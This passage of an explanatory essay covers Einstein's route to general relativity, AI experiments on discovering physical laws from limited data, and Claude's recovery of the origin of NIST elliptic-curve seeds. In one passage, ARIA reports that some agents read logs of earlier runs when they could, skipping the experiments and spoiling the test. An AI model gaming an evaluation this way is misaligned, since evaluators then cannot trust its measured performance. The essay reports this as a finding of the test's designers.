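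In *A Simple Proof of the Uniqueness of the Einstein Field Equation*, Curiel (2016) replaces the limit on the number of derivatives with a requirement that the left side have the same physical dimensions as energy density. He proves that the Einstein tensor is then the only option in any number of spacetime dimensions. This requirement rules out q, so he counts the cosmological constant as a form of energy on the right side.

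### Starting from special relativity

Particle physicists later derived the same equations without starting from curved space or an accelerating room. They describe each force by a field with a certain spin, which determines how the field's values change between observers. A spin-0 field has one number at each point, light is a spin-1 field, and a spin-2 field has a table of numbers at each point, like the metric.

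*Gravity from self-interaction redux* (Deser, 2009) restates an argument Deser first published in 1970. In special relativity, energy and mass are equivalent, so the source of gravity should be the whole energy-momentum tensor instead of the density of matter alone. A field with this source has spin 2, and it must be massless because gravity has unlimited range. But the field itself carries energy, so it must also be a source of gravity. Including that energy changes the field, which changes its energy, and so on. Deser wrote the theory in a form where this process ends after one step, and the result is general relativity.

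Physicists dispute how much the argument proves. Padmanabhan, in *From Gravitons to Gravity*, objects that the energy of the field can legitimately be defined in infinitely many ways, and that physicists chose steps they could hardly have guessed without knowing the answer. Deser replies that the different definitions only amount to relabelling the field. *Causality as a guiding principle for physics beyond General Relativity* (2025) points out that Deser's proof shows that such a construction exists, but not that it is unique.

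Deser also acknowledges that observation must supply the starting point. His argument starts from a spin-2 field, but Nordström had built a consistent theory with spin 0. Nordström's theory agrees with Newton's for weak gravity, conserves energy and, in its final form, makes all bodies fall alike. Einstein and Adriaan Fokker even rewrote it in generally covariant form in 1914. It needs only one number at each point, so a simplicity prior might well favour it over general relativity.

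Mercury's orbit counts heavily against Nordström's theory, but in 1914 someone could still have attributed the discrepancy to unseen matter. The bending of starlight by the Sun was a better test, because Nordström's theory predicts none. Astronomers first measured it in 1919, using photographs of a solar eclipse. A superintelligence with all the physics of 1914 would have had both Nordström's theory and general relativity on a short list, but it might have needed those photographs to be confident about which was right.

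### How many bits did the principles supply?

The number of bits needed to single out general relativity depends on the prior over theories, so there is no definite figure. Yudkowsky uses 29.3 bits as an illustration. But one step is easy to estimate. If b/a could have been any value between −1 and 1 to three decimal places, conservation of energy and momentum picked out one of about 2,000 possibilities, which is worth about 11 bits.

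General covariance narrowed the possible theories much less than Einstein thought. Erich Kretschmann objected in 1917 that, with enough ingenuity, almost any theory can be written in a form that works in all coordinates. *Bootstrapping gravity* (2009) likewise argues that covariance alone can't limit the possible theories, and that the physical content comes from the equivalence principle. The assumptions that the metric is the only gravitational field and that its equations contain no derivatives beyond the second probably ruled out the most theories.

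Lovelock's proof is a calculation, so all its evidence about the world comes from its premises. Conservation of energy and momentum came from centuries of work on mechanics, heat and electricity. The limit to second derivatives followed a pattern in the laws of Newton and Maxwell. Requiring agreement with Newton brought in nearly everything astronomers had learned about the planets. Einstein therefore had an enormous number of observations that any new theory had to fit, even though very few of them contradicted Newton.

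In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky gives much the same explanation. He argues that Einstein worked out what character the other laws of physics shared and used it to predict the next law. Einstein's prior was over possible characters of physical law, and he had updated it on data from all of physics. This explains well where the bits came from, but not why the same reasoning first led Einstein to the wrong theory.

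### The wrong theory of 1913

In late 1912, Einstein wrote the correct equations for weak gravity in his notebook, then rejected them because they implied that space would curve slightly. He believed that a weak, unchanging gravitational field affects only the rate of clocks and leaves space flat, though he had warned in an earlier paper that the assumption of flat space might be wrong. The slight curvature doesn't affect the motion of slow bodies, so the equations didn't actually conflict with Newton's theory. Straumann estimates that the mistake delayed Einstein by almost three years.

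Einstein and Grossmann published equations that hold only in certain coordinates. Einstein had found them by following the pattern of Maxwell's equations while requiring energy conservation and agreement with Newton, an approach that Janssen and Renn call his physical strategy. He later devised an argument that no generally covariant equations were acceptable.

In June 1913, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated what the new theory predicted for Mercury. They got 1,800 arcseconds per century, and Einstein wrote "independently checked" next to it. But they had made the Sun ten times too heavy, which made the result a hundred times too large, and the correct figure was 18. They looked for other effects that could supply the missing 25 or so. One was the Sun's rotation, but they found that its effect was far too small and in the wrong direction. Einstein kept quiet about the result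 and continued working on the theory.

By late 1915 Einstein had found that the theory also didn't treat rotation as he wanted, and that his proof that its equations were the only possible ones was flawed. He returned to general covariance and published four papers in four weeks. In the third, on 18 November, he derived the 43 arcseconds. The calculation also showed him that space isn't flat even around a weak source, which removed his reason for rejecting the right equations in 1912. He published the final equations a week later.

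### Was Einstein entitled to be sure?

Yudkowsky begins *Einstein's Arrogance* with the story that a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the 1919 eclipse observations contradicted his theory. "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord," Einstein replied. "The theory is correct." Yudkowsky defends Einstein by arguing that anyone who singles out the right theory probably already has enough evidence to be nearly certain of it.

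The notebook is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument. In 1912 Einstein gave the right weak-field equations his full attention and rejected them. A year later, with practically the same evidence, he settled on the wrong field equations. The argument applies only to someone who has settled on the correct theory, and in 1913 Einstein couldn't tell that he hadn't.

Yudkowsky could answer, largely correctly, that the evidence was sufficient and Einstein used it poorly. No new observation corrected the mistake, so a better reasoner might have had the final equations three years earlier. This supports Yudkowsky's claim in *Einstein's Speed* that Einstein made no errors that needed further experiments to correct. But Einstein listed the figure of 18 for Mercury's orbit among his reasons for giving up the 1913 theory, whereas Yudkowsky says that, as far as he knows, Einstein used the orbit only to check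 the finished theory.

Some of Einstein's confidence also rested on poor grounds. In 1952 he wrote that his equations would be convincing even if light did not bend and Mercury's orbit showed no anomaly, because they eliminate any fixed standard of unaccelerated motion. Norton replies that no principle of nature forbids such a standard, and that only experience can show whether one exists. Einstein had also expected the theory to satisfy what he called Mach's principle, the idea that a body's resistance to acceleration comes entirely from the other matter in the universe. The theory does not satisfy it, and he eventually dropped the principle.

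### Does discovery need a leap?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws a different lesson from the same history. He distinguishes induction, which finds patterns in data, from deduction, which works out the consequences of axioms, and abduction, which invents a new hypothesis to explain something surprising. He thinks language models are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but can't do the kind of abduction that physics needs.

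His argument against induction is that there was almost nothing to learn from. A program trained to reduce errors would have found that Newton's theory made hardly any. A program looking for the shortest description of the data might have added a planet, Vulcan, instead of replacing the theory. The table supports him here. Mercury's orbit favours general relativity over an adjustable planet by only 2.9 bits, so if curved spacetime takes even 3 bits more to describe than the planet, the planet gives the shorter total description.

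But that comparison covers only the data on gravity. A program that had to describe gravity, light and electricity with a single consistent theory couldn't keep both Newton's instant attraction and special relativity, whether or not it assumed Vulcan existed. Zahavy accepts that an AI could notice the contradiction but doesn't count it as an error signal, though it would be one for a reasoner trying to compress all of physics at once.

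Zahavy also concedes that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and could find the mistake about flat space by trying different sets of assumptions. But he argues that it couldn't come up with the equivalence principle. Einstein did so by imagining how it would feel to fall from a roof, and Zahavy suggests that an AI would need a realistic simulated world to carry out such thought experiments.

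Einstein wrote that "no reasonable person" would have found the theory without the equivalence principle. But physicists have since derived the same equations without it, using the spin-2 argument, though they already knew the answer. Norton suggests that the equal fall of all bodies might have been enough of a clue, though he doesn't press the point. He also shows that the equivalence principle was a less reliable guide than Einstein remembered. Einstein restricted it to infinitely small regions in 1912 because it conflicted with the conservation of momentum, and it failed completely in the 1913 theory.

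New axioms are also easier to propose than to justify. A machine could generate millions of them, and Einstein's own leaps included Mach's principle as well as the equivalence principle. He most needed a way to tell good axioms from bad ones, and he did much of this by requiring energy conservation and agreement with Newton's theory. So Zahavy is right that fitting curves to data on gravity wouldn't have been enough, but he hasn't shown that the missing step requires a real or simulated body.

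### The theorists who were wrong

Zahavy suggests that strong convictions drive discovery, citing Johannes Kepler's belief in the central importance of the Sun. Leslie (2026), in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, adds Michael Faraday's religious belief in the unity of nature. But both examples are convictions that turned out to be useful. Kepler was just as convinced that the spacing of the planets came from five nested regular solids, which is false.

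The economist Robin Hanson made a similar objection in the comments on *Einstein's Arrogance*. He argued that most theorists believe they are right but are wrong, so Einstein may have reasoned the same way and been lucky. Yudkowsky replies in *Einstein's Speed* that there are too many possible theories for luck to explain Einstein's success, and that Einstein was right several times in a row.

A calculation shows how much luck can explain. Suppose 1,000 theorists are choosing among 100 million theories. If they all guess at random, the chance that any of them is right is about 1 in 100,000. If each of them instead has 16.6 bits of good evidence, about 1,000 candidates remain, and when each theorist picks one of those at random, on average one will be right. Historians will remember that person for finding one theory in 100 million, but even with the evidence, each theorist had only a 1 in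 1,000 chance of being right.

Picking out one theory in 100 million takes 26.6 bits, and singling out the one successful theorist among 1,000 in hindsight accounts for about 10 of them. Yudkowsky is right that the rest must come from evidence. But the successful theorist could still have had far too little evidence to be confident, so Einstein's success doesn't show that his confidence was justified.

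Repeated success is harder to explain by luck. If Einstein had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success each time, he would have had a one in a million chance of succeeding twice. He had already produced special relativity, and his 1905 proposal that light comes in separate packets of energy also turned out to be right, which is good evidence of unusual skill.

Einstein's later failures are also evidence about his methods. From the 1920s until his death in 1955, he tried to combine gravity and electromagnetism in one theory. *Einstein's Working Sheets and His Search For a Unified Field Theory* (2019) describes his methods in the search for general relativity as "uniquely successful", but none of his unified theories worked. To go beyond general relativity, he had to drop some of the assumptions that Lovelock's theorem later made explicit, and he tried both a fifth dimension and a metric with extra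 components. Each change allowed many new theories, and he had no fact like the equal fall of all bodies to help him choose among them.

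## Can current AI systems find physical laws from limited data?

Researchers can train an AI system only on text that predates Einstein's discoveries and see whether it makes them too, whereas nobody can rerun Einstein's career to see how much of his success was luck. They can also show a system the orbits of planets without telling it the law of gravity, or let it experiment in an invented world whose laws it can't have read about.

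### The Einstein test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind's CEO, Demis Hassabis, proposed what he calls the Einstein test. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he sees it as a test for artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

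A cutoff of 1906 would be a much harder test than one of 1911. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight, though by only half the right amount. A complete library of 1911 would therefore contain the idea that Zahavy thinks a language model couldn't come up with. The system would still have to connect gravity with curved space and find the field equations.

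The result would also depend on what the testers include in the question. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving the system observations from before relativity, plus "consistency constraints". If those constraints were the four requirements Einstein set himself in 1912, much of the remaining work would be calculation, and a correct answer would be weaker evidence that the system can discover physical laws.

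Scoring is a problem too. A system that listed a thousand theories of gravity, including general relativity, would have invented the theory without having grounds to prefer it. A fairer test would ask for a single theory, or for a probability for each. Einstein would have failed that test in 1913, when he and Grossmann published the wrong equations.

### Models that have read only old text

Michael Hla built an early attempt, GPT-1900, with 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and trained it on about 22 billion tokens, or word fragments, of old text. He then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, to make it reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* lists three of them: the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the spectrum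 of light from hot objects, and radioactive decay. Some of the model's answers about light were partly right.

The model had a good deal of help with those answers, because Hla knew which observations to show it. A physicist in 1900 had many unexplained results and couldn't tell which ones would overturn physics. If there were 1,000 such results, picking the right three would take about 27 bits of information, about as much as picking one theory out of 100 million.

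Later knowledge can also leak into the training data. A second card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, reports that the standard version of the model was trained on some text from after 1900, so Hla also trained a stricter version.

A larger model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its cutoff is too late for Hassabis's test, because encyclopaedias already covered general relativity by then. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) proposes testing such models on later inventions instead, such as those described in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines or the patents for the helicopter and the photocopier.

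The researchers have already tried an easier test, in which they showed models of this kind a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. Given a program that shifts every letter of a message five places along the alphabet, Talkie wrote the program that shifts them back by changing a plus sign to a minus. All the correct programs were either single lines or small changes to the examples, but these models had never read about a digital computer, so they were generalising a little way beyond their training data.

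### Leaks and weak models

Keeping later facts out is hard. Levine and colleagues filtered their text with a program for detecting anachronisms, but Talkie can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The text had to come from scans of printed pages, and the newest scanning software tends to insert modern facts.

Older scanning software causes a different problem by making many mistakes. For the same amount of computing, a model trained on its output achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning of the text raised this to 70%.

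Training a model built on old text to hold a conversation can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used a present-day Claude model to judge Talkie's answers, and after this training an earlier version of Talkie wrote in bulleted lists. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from responses written by a modern language model.

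For their own model, TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only responses built from the words of a source published by 1913, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". The model has 7.2 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens. To check whether later information had leaked into the models, they measured how many bits per byte (roughly, per character) each model needed to encode descriptions of 2,344 historical events from between 1700 and 2025. As expected, the old-text models needed more bits for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model needed about the same for every period.

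They also asked the models about 1,744 of the events. The table combines those answers with scores on the harder half of a school science test, where guessing gets about 25%.

| Model | Last year of text | Earlier events recalled with the right year | Later events it knew something about | School science score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
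| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.9% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 2025 | not tested | not tested | 51.6% |

The low figures for later events may understate how many of those events were in the training data. TypewriterLM showed some knowledge of only 20.3% of the events from before its cutoff, though its training text presumably covered most of them. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, about 3% of the later events were in its training data. Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other long-running series. Library catalogues can date every volume of a series to the year the series began.

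Even a tiny amount of later text in the training data could invalidate the Einstein test. At about 1.5 bits per letter, an 18-letter phrase can carry 27 bits, enough to single out a theory. One misdated popular article saying that gravity is the curvature of space and time would reveal the most important idea, and the article would probably go unnoticed among billions of words.

We would learn even less from a failure. GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on harder school science questions, so if it failed to discover general relativity, we would still not know whether the physics of 1900 contained enough evidence to infer the theory. The modern wording of the questions may partly explain its poor score. On a different test, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% when Luo and colleagues had the questions rewritten in old-fashioned English. TypewriterLM was also trained on very little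 of what Einstein read. Its training text is entirely in English, and scientific papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of it. Most of the physics papers Einstein relied on were in German, and the main paper on the mathematics of curved spaces was in French.

The amount of text isn't obviously too small, though. Someone who read eight hours a day for fifty years would read fewer than three billion words, a small fraction of TypewriterLM's training data. People learn far more from each page, partly because they have a better prior and partly because they also learn from things other than reading. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That would make success more likely but leaks more damaging, since a more capable model retains more of its training data.

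### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model trained on numbers instead of text can't have read the answer in a misdated journal. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law of gravitation. Kepler could predict where the planets would be without that law, which also gives the forces on them and applies to falling apples.

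Researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of either a week or six months. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, learned to predict each position from the earlier ones. Its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation, even for solar systems it hadn't seen.

The next step uses the idea behind the no-free-lunch theorem, that every learner must favour some generalisations over others. Giving a network a few examples of a new task and checking its predictions for other cases can show which generalisations it favours. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine all later motion. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of those quantities, and trained a copy of the network on each.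 A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should give similar answers whenever those quantities are similar. Instead, the copies often gave different answers for nearly identical situations and similar answers for very different ones.

Vafa and colleagues then tested the network on gravity directly. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points along the planets' orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the force at the other 99% poorly. In a larger test on simulated systems, they used the equation-finding program PySR to look for a formula that matched the network's predicted forces. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m)), where m is one of the two masses. Three of the five didn't include distance.

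These formulas probably shouldn't be taken literally, since PySR also returned needlessly complicated equations when Guimerà and Sales-Pardo gave it a constant plus noise. But the procedure works when the predictions are good. Vafa and colleagues checked this by giving the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts the force from the two most similar known cases. PySR found Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

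### Did the orbits contain the answer?

The network may have done worse than the simple method because only the simple method was given the planets' masses. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so nobody could work out the mass from the recorded positions.

This doesn't explain the failure. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removed the mass from the problem. In the larger test, they included two true forces from each system in the training data, enough to work out the missing constant. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses can be worked out from the motions, and the results were just as poor. In the formula PySR found there, the force falls off exponentially with distance.

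The format of the data may have mattered more. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 labels and had to learn which labels were neighbours. Each label covers about two million kilometres, roughly the size of the second difference in the Earth's weekly positions, from which its acceleration is estimated. For planets further out, the second difference is much smaller than one label. Three consecutive positions therefore give very little information about the force, and the network would have had to combine many of them to infer it. Training rewarded only predicting the next position, which is easier to do by continuing a familiar curve.

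The researchers found a similar pattern with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted a legal next move. But when the researchers trained them to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced an incorrect board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. They had apparently kept little beyond what they needed to predict the next move.

A network with a different inductive bias did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits. Vafa and colleagues cite this 2023 work by Pablo Lemos and others, who built Newton's laws of motion into the network's design. Orbits can therefore be enough for a learner that starts with the correct relation between force and motion. However, the researchers supplied the laws of motion, which were a large part of what Newton had to discover.

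Vafa and colleagues also ran a small trial with three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a star, along with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and the researchers did not recover Newton's law from any model's predictions.

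Here the data clearly were sufficient. The researchers print part of one of the prompts, and two of its known values show the pattern:

| Position | Distance squared | Number given | Number × distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−26.06, −7.01) | 728.26 | 0.0000290767 | 0.021176 |
| (−26.04, −7.08) | 728.21 | 0.0000290934 | 0.021186 |

The products agree to within 0.05%, about what rounding the positions would produce. Two nearby points can't distinguish an inverse-square law from an inverse-cube law, but ten readings spread over the whole record easily could, because the planet's distance from its star changes by about 5% over that span. The inverse-square law was certainly in these models' training data, so they must have failed either to consider it here or to check it. That is a failure of reasoning, and newer models may well avoid it.

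### Agents in invented worlds

Albert, a system built by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), chooses its own experiments, whereas the orbit networks had to use the data they were given. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (5 June 2026), ARIA describes testing Albert in five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five hidden rules that are completely atypical of Earth, so textbook knowledge doesn't help much.

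Albert consists of several copies of a language model that do different jobs. One explores the world with the three to six instruments available. Another proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third picks the most useful hypothesis to test, and a fourth carries out the experiment. They repeat this until the third decides the theory is complete or 24 hours have passed. Two language models then count how many of the true rules appear in the final theory, and people checked many of their counts.

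With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. With either model, it found at most three of the five rules in each of physics, ecology and genetics. No model that ARIA tested found every rule, though scores had risen sharply over the previous six months.

ARIA's scoring was generous in two ways. First, it ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. Suppose a model has an independent 40% chance of finding each of five rules. It would find two rules per run on average, but its best of three runs would average 2.9. Second, ARIA didn't penalize wrong rules, so a theory with five true rules and twenty false ones would have got full marks. But it also gave no credit for rules that were partly right.

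The scores therefore mainly measure whether Albert proposed the true rules, and they don't show how reliable its theories are. A chemist who acted on a list of twenty-five rules of which only five were true would usually be wrong.

ARIA also found that when old logs were accessible, some agents tried to read about previous attempts instead of doing the experiments. As ARIA points out, the logs are useful evidence, so reading them is sensible for anyone trying to find the rules. But it spoils the test, so the researchers had to isolate the runs from one another.

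### Passing on prediction and explanation

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, May 2026) is a stricter test of the same kind, with 22 simulated worlds that have unfamiliar laws of motion. Some have forces that fade unusually fast with distance or change over time, and others have invisible particles or extra dimensions. In each round, an agent chooses where to place test particles and their starting speeds, then receives a slightly noisy record of their motion. At the end, it must submit an explanation in words and a program that predicts new motions.

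To pass, the program's squared error must be below 10% of the natural variation in the particles' positions, and the explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1. A language model marks the explanation against criteria that people wrote. Wiemann and colleagues tested eleven models, with five attempts at every world. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Worlds passed per attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts | Average explanation score | Typical prediction error (1 = as bad as guessing the average position) |
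|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.29 | 6.7 |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is strikingly large for consecutive versions of the same product. All of these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and the two strongest ran at roughly medium reasoning settings, so the best models at the end of 2026 would probably score higher.

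The strongest agents mostly failed on the same worlds each time. If Claude Opus 4.7 had a 26.4% chance of passing each world on every attempt, it would pass 78% of them at least once in five attempts. It passed half, so the other eleven worlds were much harder for it. The hardest worlds had hidden structure, such as three species of particle or unseen matter. More attempts would also be less useful outside a test, where there is no grader to identify which of the five theories is right.

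GPT-5.5 had the smallest prediction errors but passed fewer worlds than Claude Opus 4.7. Its explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, while its predictions kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues think it tends to settle on a type of law early and then adjust the numbers in it. Most of its failures came from never trying the right kind of law, which more data of the same kind would not have fixed.

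This finding is a problem for the argument that a superintelligence could keep every theory under consideration. Perhaps it could, but one of the best systems of early 2026 still had major difficulty thinking of the right hypothesis, even with plenty of evidence.

Claude Opus 4.7's failures were more varied and often involved its choice of experiments. In one example, an agent took measurements at too few times to notice that the force itself was changing, so its data could not identify the law, although other available experiments would have made this possible. To test the effect of experiment choice, Wiemann and colleagues also ran trials with randomly placed particles. Both leading models did worse in these trials than when they chose their own experiments, while the open-source models did about equally well either way.

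A well-designed experiment can also overcome a lot of noise. In a world with 26 particles, Claude Opus 4.7 kept high explanation scores even when the noise was half as large as the natural variation. It recognised the noise and planned its experiments to reduce its effect. In a world with two particles, explanations collapsed once the noise passed 20%.

The worlds are still much simpler than real physics. They have at most a few dozen particles, their instruments are never faulty, and people wrote their laws for the purpose. A single Claude model marked all the explanations and could have favoured other Claude models, although it rated GPT-5.5's explanations higher when both models had only two, four or eight rounds.

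### Other tests of law discovery

Wiemann and colleagues describe three earlier tests that give the agent more of the problem's structure at the start. NewtonBench has 324 tasks based on altered versions of known laws. The best models tested got about 30% of the complex tasks right, and even a little noise halved their performance. PhysGym's 97 problems name the relevant variables and vary how much background knowledge the agent receives, which makes it possible to measure how much of its success comes from prior knowledge. Gravity-Bench limits the number of observations an agent can make of two orbiting bodies, so it is the closest of the three to a test of inference from sparse data.

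None of these scores measures how close an agent came to the best possible use of its data. Measuring that would require a calculation like the one Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues made for equations, which gives the noise level above which no method could succeed. Without it, an agent could have failed either because it reasoned badly or because its observations weren't enough.

Wiemann and colleagues cite some direct evidence of bad reasoning from a 2026 analysis by Martiño Ríos-García and others of how AI agents reasoned in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised their beliefs in response to a refutation in only 26%. Some agents reached the right answer anyway. An agent that reasons this way may think of a true law, but its confidence isn't a good reason for others to rely on that law.

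### From equations to principles

In all the invented worlds, someone had already decided there was a law to find. Shalyt and colleagues argue that the greatest discoveries in physics involve more than finding such a law. They sort discoveries into three rough categories: new solutions or predictions, new equations, and new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as calculus or general relativity. They give examples of AI discoveries in the first two categories, including protein structures and a formula for the concentration of dark matter, but put only a question mark in the third.

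Shalyt and colleagues think AI systems can already invent hypotheses but are bad at judging which ones are worth years of work. AI systems have refuted well-known mathematical conjectures with unexpected constructions, and they argue that a large enough search will readily produce new ideas. Good physicists rarely write down how they decide which ideas to pursue, so models have little to learn from. Training also pushes language models towards the consensus in a field, and a revolutionary idea looks wrong from within that consensus. However, GPT-5.5's failures in DiscoverPhysics suggest that AI systems still have trouble inventing the right hypotheses too.

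As a remedy, they propose a system that tries out temporary axioms, derives the consequences with algebra software and revises the axioms when it finds a contradiction. Contradictions would take the place of the prediction errors used in ordinary training. This approach would suit a problem like the conflict between special relativity and Newtonian gravity.

Einstein abandoned the 1913 theory partly because it failed to explain Mercury's orbit, so Shalyt and colleagues oversimplify slightly when they describe him as starting from principles and turning to observations only afterwards. The question mark in their third category is weak evidence about AI. If physicists produce a new framework about once a decade, an AI system as good as all of them together would have an 82% chance of producing none in two years. Two years without one therefore provides at most 0.3 bits of evidence that AI is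 worse.

There may also be no simple, testable theories left to find. Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing this by checking whether AI systems can reliably find laws in artificial worlds and rediscover known theories from old data. If they can do both, but still find nothing comparable in the real world, the obstacle might lie in physics itself. AI systems could not yet reliably find laws in artificial worlds in May 2026, when the best agent failed all five attempts on half the worlds in DiscoverPhysics.

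## What hidden facts have been recovered from scant records?

In October 2026, an AI system worked out where five numbers had come from, a question that had puzzled cryptographers for about 25 years. Each number is only 160 binary digits long.

The numbers belong to a US standard for digital signatures, which websites and software use to prove who they are. The standard relies on elliptic curves, equations of the form

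y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

where "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number p. As far as anyone knows, nearly every value of b makes signatures practically impossible to forge, but someone who knew of a rare weak value could choose it on purpose. The designers therefore didn't choose b directly. They took an arbitrary number called a seed, ran it through a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, and calculated b from the output. However, a designer could still have tried billions of seeds and kept one that led to a weak curve.

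The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds, and the US standards agency, NIST, published them in 2000 without explaining their origin. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that people had reason to be suspicious, because the NSA put a backdoor in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

### The forgotten joke

According to Robinson's *A Good Day for Cryptography* (2026), two NSA engineers produced the seeds, but years later nobody could remember exactly how. One of the engineers, Jerry Solinas, recalled hashing a humorous English sentence. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a version of the story in which the sentence was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas, who died in early 2023, tried every similar sentence he could think of, but none produced the seeds.

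Later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered $12,288 for the solution, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity. He invited password crackers to take part because they are experts at guessing phrases. The sentence may end in a full stop, and it probably included a counter in an unknown format. He warned that some details of the story could be wrong, since human memory is fallible.

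Each failed guess ruled out only one sentence. The search could not have succeeded, because the engineers hadn't used a sentence.

### How Claude found the source

Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of the company's AI, Claude, without mentioning the sentence theory. Leaving it out may have helped, although Claude could have read about the theory in its training data. Some Anthropic staff had previously looked for a sentence and found nothing, according to Owen (2026) in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*.

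Claude guessed that the engineers had used a random number generator from the standard library of the C programming language, and wrote a program to look for traces of one. The first clue came from seeds that the bounty didn't cover. NIST had published ten seeds, five for the curves in the bounty and five for a less popular family. In four of the ten, every group of 32 binary digits begins with a 0.

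A seed contains five such groups, so a random seed has this property with probability 1/32. The chance that at least four out of ten random seeds have it is 1 in 5,810. That is about 12.5 bits of evidence for a process that always leaves the first digit at 0. In 2000, anyone could have noticed the pattern by writing the seeds in groups.

The generator lrand48 produces this pattern. It stores a 48-digit binary number, called its state. At each step it multiplies the state by a fixed constant, adds another constant and keeps the last 48 binary digits. It outputs only the top 31 digits of the state, so each output starts with a 0 when a program stores it in 32 digits.

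The five seeds in the bounty don't show the pattern because the engineers' program built them from smaller pieces, eight digits at a time. But each seed has 160 digits and the state has only 48, so one seed contains more than enough information to determine the state. Claude recovered the state with a standard algorithm for this type of problem. The generator's steps are as easy to calculate backwards as forwards, so Claude could also work out the number that started each run.

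The starting numbers turned out to be clock readings in Unix time, which counts seconds from the start of 1970. For P-256, a widely used curve, the number was 871,696,354, or 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The program had drawn one candidate seed after another and tested whether each gave a usable curve. According to Antipov (2026), in *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ*, the investigation took Claude less than half an hour.

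Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result by writing his own version of the program. It gives these histories for the five seeds:

| Curve | When the generator started (UTC) | Position of the published seed | Usable seeds skipped before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th | 0 |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th | 0 |
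| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd | 1 |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th | 0 |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th | 3 |

The same method reproduces five more seeds from an earlier industry standard.

### Could the match be a coincidence?

There were 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, so it takes about 26 bits to specify one of them. Specifying a position among the first 8,000 candidates takes another 13. The program could therefore have produced about 2³⁹ different seeds in those two years, out of 2¹⁶⁰ possible numbers of that length. The chance that an unrelated number would be among them is

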